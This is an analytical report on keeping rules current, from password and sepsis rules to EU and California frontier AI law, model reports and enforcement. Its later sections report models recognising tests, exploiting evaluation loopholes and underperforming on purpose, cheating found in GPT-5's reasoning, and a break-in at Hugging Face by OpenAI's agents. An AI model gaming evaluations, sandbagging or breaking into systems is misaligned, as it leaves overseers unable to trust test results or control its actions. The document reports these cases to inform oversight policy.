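Card companies impose the payment-card standard by contract on businesses that handle card data. Its previous version required a password change every 90 days and offered no alternative, according to Cloudaware's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*. Under version 4, a business can instead analyse the security of accounts continuously and adjust access in real time. Neither is necessary where users log in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, according to the FAQ of the PCI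 Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard. A business can therefore satisfy both NIST and the card companies, but it needs more advanced technology than forced password changes require.

### Why companies kept the old rule

The German reversal is the best evidence of how organisations respond. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) compares a survey of German companies with one from 2019, just before the federal office changed its advice. When asked to describe their password policy, 39 of 54 companies mentioned regular changes in 2019, and 28 of 80 did in 2023. When asked directly in 2023, more companies, 45 per cent, said they still used them.

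Companies can earn a security certificate by following the federal office's guidance. The certificate lasts three years and involves a yearly audit, so Gerlitz and colleagues reasoned that changes to the guidance should reach industry within three years. Their 2023 survey took place almost exactly three years after the advice changed. They recruited participants through the office's newsletter, so companies in general were probably slower to adopt the change than those surveyed.

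Of the 36 people who explained in 2023 why their companies kept the rule, 17 said it improved security. Others cited official requirements, customers who insisted on it, or their own chief executive. One respondent, whose company was dropping the rule, wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." Some companies also had nothing to put in its place. Of 66 participants who answered a question about detecting stolen passwords, 25 said their companies had no technical checks, often because they lacked money, staff or a simple tool.

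Fear of blame may also help keep outdated rules in place. If thieves break into a company that has just abolished regular password changes, people will ask the security manager why. A manager who keeps the rule can point to years of common practice, while the staff put up with small annoyances.

### Sepsis and a measure that changed in part

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2001 the emergency physician Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial of 263 patients at one hospital in Detroit. For the first six hours, half received "early goal-directed therapy", in which doctors adjusted fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to reach set targets. One target was the oxygen level in a large vein near the heart, measured with a catheter. Of the patients treated this way, 30.5 per cent died in hospital, compared with 46.5 per cent of the others,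 a difference of about one life for every six patients treated.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort by intensive care societies, included the targets in its 2004 guidelines and kept them in 2008 and 2012. Three much larger trials then compared the therapy with usual care.

| Trial | Where | Patients | Deaths with the therapy | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS, 2014 | United States | 1,341 | 21.0% at 60 days | 18.9% at 60 days |
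| ARISE, 2014 | Mainly Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% at 90 days | 18.8% at 90 days |
| ProMISe, 2015 | England | 1,260 | 29.5% at 90 days | 29.2% at 90 days |

Chance could explain all the differences. Usual care had improved since 2001, partly because the Detroit trial had persuaded doctors to treat sepsis urgently, and most patients in the new trials had received fluids and antibiotics before they joined. The trials therefore show that the targets add nothing to prompt care, but not that prompt care is useless.

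Medicare introduced its sepsis measure, SEP-1, in October 2015, about seven months after the last of these trials. Its developers had taken account of the new evidence, and doctors could record a physical examination instead of using the catheter. But the measure still set a fixed dose of fluid, 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, for patients with very low blood pressure or high lactate, a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. Someone who weighs 90 kilograms would get 2.7 litres, which can be dangerous if their heart or kidneys are failing. Medicare later let doctors give less if they recorded a reason.

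A hospital passes SEP-1 for a patient only if it completes every step that applies. If staff give the right antibiotics and fluids but forget to repeat a required blood test, the case counts as a failure.

Researchers disagree about whether SEP-1 saves lives. Chanu Rhee and colleagues examined 114 American hospitals in 2021 and found that lactate testing rose sharply after the measure began, but deaths among patients with suspected sepsis did not fall. In 2022 Sean Townsend and colleagues, some of whom had helped develop the measure, compared similar Medicare patients. They found that 21.8 per cent of those who received all the required care died within 30 days, against 27.5 per cent of those who did not. This comparison has the same weakness as the pneumonia study behind the four-hour rule, because patients who are easier to diagnose may be more likely to survive anyway.

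A 2025 systematic review by James Ford and colleagues found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that SEP-1 reduces deaths. Medicare had already decided in 2023, while the benefit was still in dispute, that SEP-1 scores would affect hospitals' payments from the 2026 financial year.

### Ways to keep requirements current

Guidelines go out of date at very different rates. Paul Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 US clinical guidelines in 2001 and estimated that half were outdated within 5.8 years. They advised reassessing guidelines every three years. In 2014 Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines and found that about 8 per cent were outdated after one year and 22 per cent after four. Both samples were small. A fixed timetable will still review some recommendations too late and others more often than they need.

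Panels that write "living" guidelines keep searching for new evidence and revise single recommendations when it changes. In its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs, the WHO advised against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients in November 2020. In April 2022, after new trials, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care. Living guidelines need permanent staff and money. They speed up changes to the advice, but someone must still correct every contract or performance measure that quotes the old version.

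Expiry dates make people who want to keep a rule argue for it. ISO committees must review each standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. The PCI Security Standards Council printed an end date, 31 March 2025, beside certain requirements that newer ones would replace, so businesses and auditors knew in advance when to change their templates. A date forces a decision, but the decision can still be a poor one, such as the requirement on customer passwords that took effect that same day.

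Medicare can also retire a hospital measure if nearly all hospitals score well on it, if better scores do not lead to better results for patients, if it no longer matches current guidelines, or if its costs outweigh its benefits. The first criterion is the easiest to apply because officials already have the scores. Testing the effect on patients takes research, and researchers may disagree, as they do about SEP-1. Medicare may therefore find it easier to retire a harmless measure that nearly all hospitals pass than a doubtful one that many fail.

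Retiring a measure can also undo good work. In 2014 the National Health Service stopped paying English general practices for meeting 12 indicators of good care. Martin Minchin and colleagues found in 2018 that recorded performance fell at once on all 12. Some doctors may only have stopped recording what they did, which is impossible to tell from the records.

### The cost of frequent change

Every revision makes organisations rewrite software, retrain staff and pay for new audits, and a small company may spend more on complying than it gains from a slightly better rule. Revising the text also takes a lot of work. NIST (2025) spent almost four years on its latest guidelines, published two drafts and received nearly 6,000 comments, up from about 1,400 for the 2017 edition.

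Revisions also give interested parties a chance to weaken a rule. Consultation brings in people who know what works in practice, but the companies a rule binds have the resources to answer every consultation, as industry's large share of the responses to the SBTi suggests. The people the rule protects may not know a consultation is open.

Frequent updating can also spread mistakes. A hospital that rewrote its rules after every trial with striking results would have adopted the Detroit targets and tight blood sugar control in 2001, and later abandoned both. Waiting for a second trial before making such advice compulsory would have avoided some of the trouble. But if the first result had been right, patients would have died because of the delay, so waiting makes most sense where the treatment is risky or the study is small.

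Rule-makers can reduce the need for revision by writing alternatives into the requirement. The payment-card standard, for example, accepts continuous analysis of accounts in place of a password change, so a business with good security can follow newer advice without waiting for the next edition. A business without the staff or tools for that analysis must still change passwords every 90 days or add a second login factor.

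## How AI safety reports have entered rules for frontier AI

Rules for frontier AI can go out of date faster than rules for passwords or sepsis, because the models change within months. The drafters of the first such rules, in Brussels and California, knew this, and each group had a recent expert report to draw on. They took mainly categories from the reports, such as which risks a company must assess and what it must publish, and left most of the numbers to the companies. The most important number in both laws, a threshold for training computation, did not come from the reports.

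### How the EU chose its systemic risks

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and limit systemic risks. It relies on a Code of Practice to help identify those risks. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, appointed independent experts to lead four working groups on the code. About 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

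Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk while also chairing the International AI Safety Report. Two vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera and Rishi Bommasani, had helped write the report's interim version, published in May 2024. The AI Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, and few people know the evidence well enough to do either job. But as with the UN panel, the overlap makes agreement between the two documents weak evidence that either lists the right risks. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, so Bengio did not control the list.

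On 19 December 2024, the chairs published *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which listed ten considerations for choosing the risks. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it would spread quickly or be impossible to reverse. The last three were whether companies could assess the risk, whether anyone had already shown how to assess part of it, and "coverage", meaning that major international documents sufficiently recognised it. The interim report was one of the chairs' four examples of such documents, along with a G7 code of conduct and papers from the UN and the OECD.

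A risk can pass the coverage test whether or not experts agree about it. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, described sharp disagreement over loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee or stop an AI system. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The Code lists loss of control as a risk without mentioning this disagreement.

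The list lost one entry between the second draft and the final text.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of human oversight; large-scale illegal discrimination | Yes |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The first four | No |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The first four | No |

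### Indicators with a target of 100 per cent

The second draft asked each company to write a safety framework that divides every risk into tiers of severity and assigns safeguards to each tier. The chairs proposed "key performance indicators" to track this, several with a target of 100 per cent. One was the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable tier and explained its choice. Another was the percentage of tiers for which the company had described safeguards or stated that none yet existed.

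A company that divides five risks into three tiers each has 15 tiers. It scores 93 per cent if it describes tested safeguards for 14 of them and leaves one blank, but 100 per cent if it writes "no safeguards exist yet" beside all 15. The company also influences the denominator, as hospitals did under the four-hour pneumonia rule. A company that identifies only the five compulsory risks and defines an unacceptable tier for each scores 100 per cent, while a more careful company that identifies eight risks and has done this for seven scores 87.5 per cent.

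The chairs had foreseen such problems. They wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", called the indicators preliminary, and expected the AI Office to watch for ones that companies could circumvent.

The chairs dropped the indicators in March 2025. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), they explained only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, as part of a wider effort to simplify the text, and that the final version should not be expected to include indicators. One industry submission had complained that a fixed percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment would lock in current methods. The chairs did move some of the copyright indicators into the main text, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

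A clerk at the AI Office could have used the indicators to check whether a company's documents were complete, but not whether its safeguards worked. Without the indicators, officials have to read the documents and judge their quality, which is a better check if the office has enough skilled people and a weaker one if it does not.

The chairs made stating uncertainty a requirement. Under the second draft, a company had to estimate when its models would reach each new tier, as a range or a probability distribution if appropriate. Its report on each model had to give the conditions under which the conclusions would no longer hold. The final Code kept similar duties, so an official can object if a company gives a confident answer without such information.

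### Why discrimination became optional

The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticised the change and noted that the list also included privacy risks and risks from child sexual abuse material.

The legal argument for the change rests on the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Weak models can also reject job applicants unfairly, so discrimination is arguably not specific to the strongest ones. The second draft had already traced discrimination to models' "propensities", or tendencies, rather than their capabilities.

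The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, thought this reading too narrow. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the most capable models make existing harms much worse because so many applications rely on those models. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this argument, since it also mentions a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights.

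Supporters also argued that the change would make compliance easier because many companies already used the framework. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups replied that only one of the company frameworks mentioned in support of the draft seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Many, including those of Meta and Google, left out bias and discrimination. If regulators choose risks according to what companies already assess, they will leave out risks that companies neglect.

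The letter also cited recent evidence of subtler forms of bias in general-purpose AI. The chairs made discrimination optional, although researchers had documented it in existing systems, and kept loss of control compulsory, although the experts disagreed about it. This choice can be defended on the same ground as GRADE's exception for catastrophic harm, and the second draft similarly invoked the precautionary principle. But the strength of the scientific evidence did not determine which risks became compulsory.

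Some critics wanted loss of control removed as well. In comments on the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* called it "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The company argued that without a scientific consensus, developers could not prove they had taken proper care, and that small developers would find this hardest. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 makes the hazard much harder to call implausible. The objection about proof remains, because companies still need an agreed way to show that they have done enough.

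The final Code still covers discrimination. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that signatories must list possible risks from broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify which are systemic. A company that ignored discrimination would have broken a commitment under the second draft, whereas under the final Code it can consider discrimination, decide that the risk is not systemic and go no further. An official can check that the company considered it, but would need strong evidence to overturn the decision.

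### What "state of the art" means and who decides

The chairs avoided fixed technical rules by tying the Code to the "state of the art", which changes as methods improve. In the final text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), signatories accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", except when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. This exception may help a company with a less capable model, but tests of the strongest models have often failed to rule out serious misuse.

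The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. This is stricter than the second draft, under which companies were to use the best known procedures but did not need the most detailed, thorough or conservative framework.

A 1978 German ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar shows why such wording matters. The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished between "generally recognised rules of technology" and the "state of the art". An official applying the first standard finds out what most practitioners accept, while one applying the second has to assess the latest technical developments and take a position when experts disagree. California's law refers to "industry-consensus best practices", which is close to the first standard. The EU Code is closer to the second, which makes it more demanding but harder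 to apply.

According to *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), the AI Act and the Code do not explain how to make that judgement, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. Marta Ziosi, a co-author, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on risk assessment.

For example, one company might test whether its model helps people make biological weapons by giving the model an exam, while another might run a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. A university might then publish a third method that no company has tried. Each company could claim that its own method is the state of the art, and the AI Office has no procedure for deciding between them.

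Eder and colleagues argue that companies' own practice should not settle the matter, and that independent experts, academics and civil society should take part. They propose three criteria for a measure:

- availability, meaning that it is technically feasible now and not just an aspiration;
- proportionality, which weighs its effectiveness against its burden;
- verifiability, meaning that independent people can examine it.

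The trial with novices would meet the first criterion because a company has already run one. It might not meet the second for a small developer if it took months, and it would meet the third only if outsiders could see the design and results. The university's method would need evidence that it works on a real model.

They also propose a three-step process. First, someone monitors the gaps in current risk management. Then anyone, inside or outside the companies, can develop better methods and share evidence about them. Finally, the AI Office formally assesses these methods with help from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act, and announces the result.

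This would give companies an answer before an inspection and make the inspector's judgement easier to predict. But each announcement would put a changing standard into a fixed text, and the AI Office would have to keep that text current, something rule-makers failed to do with passwords. Requiring safeguards to be verifiable could also exclude a good one whose details a company keeps secret for security reasons. The office could reduce that problem by letting a few outside experts examine such safeguards in confidence.

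### How a research measure became a legal threshold

Before regulators can apply any of these duties, they have to decide which models are powerful enough to need them. Both the EU and California use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For the usual kind of language model, a rough formula is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds that threshold. A model of the same size would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

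In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as computation increases, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. They measured how well models predict text and did not identify an amount of computation at which a model becomes dangerous. Similarly, no study had tested the carbon dioxide limit in the classroom example.

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's AI Act set a lower threshold the following year. California legislators copied Biden's threshold into SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller models proved just as dangerous. Donald Trump revoked the executive order in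 January 2025, but later that year Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

The two laws use the computation threshold differently. EU law presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so the law does not cover a model below it, whatever that model can do. The EU law therefore reflects some of the doubt about whether computation is a good measure of danger.

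Both thresholds also become less accurate over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 1.25 × 10²⁴, well under the EU's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, developers also train more models that exceed the threshold but are no longer among the strongest. A regulator could therefore miss some capable models and spend time on ordinary ones.

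Training computation remains an attractive measure because a company can calculate it before training begins, and an official can check the figure against records of how long the chips ran. Tests of dangerous abilities come later and cost more, and their results depend on who runs them. The computation threshold works best as a way to choose which models to examine more closely.

The EU and California can both revise the figure. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the definitions as "to be updated annually", but the law only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year. If legislators ignore the recommendations, the old number stays in place.

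### From an expert report to California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its lead writers included Bommasani, who had worked on the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code.

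The group recommended principles, which the International AI Safety Report avoids doing, but it did not support or oppose any bill. It mainly argued that companies know far more than the public about the risks of their models, as tobacco companies once did about smoking, so the state should start by making them disclose what they know. Legislators used most of the principles in SB 53.

| What the expert group advised | What SB 53 requires |
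|---|---|
| Companies should disclose their safety practices. | Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for researchers who do so. | The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties. The law has no audit duty and no such protection. |
| The law should protect whistleblowers. | It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks. |
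| Companies should report harmful events. | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. |
| Thresholds should fit the purpose of each rule, and computation works best alongside other measures. | All duties apply above 10²⁶ operations. The framework duty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. |

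The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees the law as an attempt by its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to step back from direct mandates and rely on transparency.

There were reasonable arguments for removing the audit requirement. Auditors would have had no agreed criteria for judging a framework, and the companies would have chosen and paid them, an arrangement that led to false readings in Gujarat. But without the requirement, nobody has a regular duty to compare what a company publishes with what it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but will often learn of one only through a whistleblower or an accident.

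The clause on standards is the clearest case of expert consensus entering the law. According to the legislative digest published by Plural Policy, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that explains why it follows none of them has arguably met this duty. The California Governor's Office (2025), however, announced that the framework must describe how the company "has incorporated" these standards, which implies that companies have to use them. The announcement is stricter than the law, just as some accounts of the CDC's opioid guideline were stricter than the guideline.

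Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) points out, so each company writes part of the rule that binds it. A developer that promises to run a particular test for biological risks before every release breaks the law if it skips the test once, but a violation is hard to prove if it promised only to "consider appropriate testing". Vague promises are therefore legally safer, although they may look bad to customers and journalists who compare companies' frameworks.

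Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

### Rewards for following NIST's framework

Some states instead gave companies a legal defence if they follow an existing framework, usually the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST wrote that its suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework is voluntary, does not use the word "shall", and covers AI in general, not only frontier models.

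Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise complied with the latest version of the framework. The act never took effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

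A Texas law in force since January 2026 provides a similar defence. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The profile applies NIST's general framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

A court will have to decide what it means to comply substantially with a NIST document that contains no requirements. Lawyers will probably advise companies to keep a table of every suggested action with evidence for each, which would turn the document into a checklist even though NIST said it was not one. The Texas defence still has a sensible aim. It reduces companies' fear of being punished for every fault they find, which gives them a reason not to look.

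The words "most recent version" create the same problem as the Pennsylvania law on injured workers, because someone outside the state can change what the law refers to. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Such a revision could, without a vote in Texas, change what companies there must do to earn the defence. The effect is milder than in Pennsylvania because a company in Texas can choose another recognised framework.

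### Enforcement in the EU

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A provider can be fined solely for refusing to answer a request for information.

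The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office expects companies to have signed the Code by now or to comply in some other way. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

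The office has limited resources for the powers it holds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post" and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help a small team decide what to investigate.

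Officials also describe providers' duties more broadly than the Code's compulsory list of risks does. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), which relays a Commission announcement, includes cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the strongest models must address. A company that addressed only the Code's four risks might therefore not meet its legal duty.

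### The dispute over state laws in the United States

In the United States, it is unclear whether the state laws will survive. The federal government can override, or pre-empt, state law, but normally needs an act of Congress. By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed one for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Trump administration had tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could pre-empt state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

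Political pressure has had some effect on state AI legislation without a court ruling. Utah's bill on frontier AI died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado rewrote its law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have led the main attempt at a compromise in Congress. Their June draft would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's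 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). This would create at the federal level the kind of check that California dropped. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. California could not add its own audit duty even if the federal one proved weak. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January, which improves the chances of that version.

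A floor works well when laws differ in one respect, such as the number of days a company has to report an incident. It is harder to apply when they differ in several. Suppose federal law required all frontier developers to be audited every two years, while a state required annual audits only for companies with revenue above $500 million. The state's rule would be stricter for large companies and looser for small ones, and a court would have to decide which law is more protective.

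## What frontier AI developers submit as proof of safety

If Congress orders audits of frontier developers, the auditors will need documents like those that companies already have to write under the EU's Code of Practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to write a framework for judging that risk, and then a Model Report on each model they release. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends its main reasons straight away.

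### What goes into a Model Report

Biological weapons are among the risks that every signatory must assess. Each company writes scenarios in which someone uses the model to cause harm. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the risk tiers in its framework. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It records each step in the Model Report.

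A company could complete every part with very little effort. The answers in this table are invented.

| What the company supplies | A ticked box | A meaningful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | "A malicious user could ask for help with a pathogen." | The steps that a biology graduate with a rented laboratory would take, and where the model would save the most time |
| Model evaluations | A score on a multiple-choice biology exam | A trial of novices attempting the hardest steps, using a version of the model that does not refuse |
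| Risk tiers | "High: the model gives significant help." | "High: novices with the model succeed twice as often as novices with only the internet." |
| Reasons the risk is acceptable, and when they would fail | "Our safeguards are robust. We will review this if circumstances change." | "We rely on a filter. Our reasons fail if outsiders can get past it in less than a day." |
| At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Five transcripts in an appendix | Five transcripts drawn from all runs, including failed ones, with an explanation of each failure |
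| Outside evaluators | A consultancy repeats the company's own tests. | Evaluators design some of the tests and publish their own report. |

The scenarios a company writes affect how hard it has to test, because its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in those scenarios would be. A company that imagines only an amateur therefore has a lower standard to meet than one that imagines a trained chemist. The Code limits this effect by also requiring state-of-the-art methods, but its only requirement for the scenarios themselves is that their number and detail be "appropriate".

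The Code requires tiers to be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. Measurable tiers may miss what people are worried about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers on the danger that AI will rapidly improve itself: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. Companies may also estimate a risk in a single word, such as "moderate", and the Code does not attach a probability to that word as the IPCC does to "likely".

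A company must update its report when one of the conditions under which its reasons would fail comes true. A precise condition may therefore lead to more updates than a vague one, which may never apply. Even if none of the conditions comes true, companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it.

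Five samples are too few to reliably reveal a rare danger. If a model does something alarming in 1 per cent of test runs, an official who reads five transcripts has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99⁵) and would need to read about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Five can be enough to expose a badly run test, though. If a broken tool spoiled 40 per cent of runs, the official would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one spoiled run (1 − 0.6⁵). Finding these failures matters because a model whose tools fail will look less dangerous than it is. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

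A company need not use outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days can count as such a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so companies may often need the second exception.

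### Clauses written against box-ticking

An AI company that completes every item in the Code could still face enforcement, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. By contrast, a toy maker that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption that its product is safe. The Code's weaker legal status gives officials room to reject an empty report, but it also gives companies less certainty in return for signing.

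Evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of questions to find unexpected behaviour. An auditor can check how many days the testers spent on it, but needs expertise to judge whether they chose sensible things to test.

Companies must also keep a safety margin that allows for improvements to the model after testing, weaknesses in the tests and failures of the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that the risk becomes unacceptable when 30 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and 24 per cent manage it in a trial. If better prompting might add 5 points and later improvements 4, the total is 33 and the model fails. The margin makes the pass-or-fail decision account for uncertainty. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, so a company that allowed only 3 points would pass the same model.

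### Models that recognise a test

All of this evidence relies on models behaving in tests as they do in use. The second International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. For a Gujarat factory to run its filters only on the day of the auditor's visit, someone had to decide to do so, but a model may behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it.

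The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as one limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The admission is useful, but an official cannot tell from it how far to discount the results.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tried two remedies when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such a checklist can be valuable because outsiders use it to ask for facts that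 only the company has, but it depends on honest answers. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

### What companies promise and what they do

Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or state which AI abilities would make them pause development.

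A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent. Nearly half of the marks were for practices that no framework included, and another grader might have used easier criteria. The grades also measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the first public dispute over this came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, so an auditor could not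 have settled the matter from the framework alone.

Safeguards may also be missing where nobody thought to check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article for The Next Web, that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months while contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models. The company disclosed this in its August report and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. If an official had asked in February whether Anthropic used such filters, the company could truthfully have said yes. The disclosure shows that a company's own report can contain bad news, which is a point in favour of requiring such reports.

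### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's risk reports

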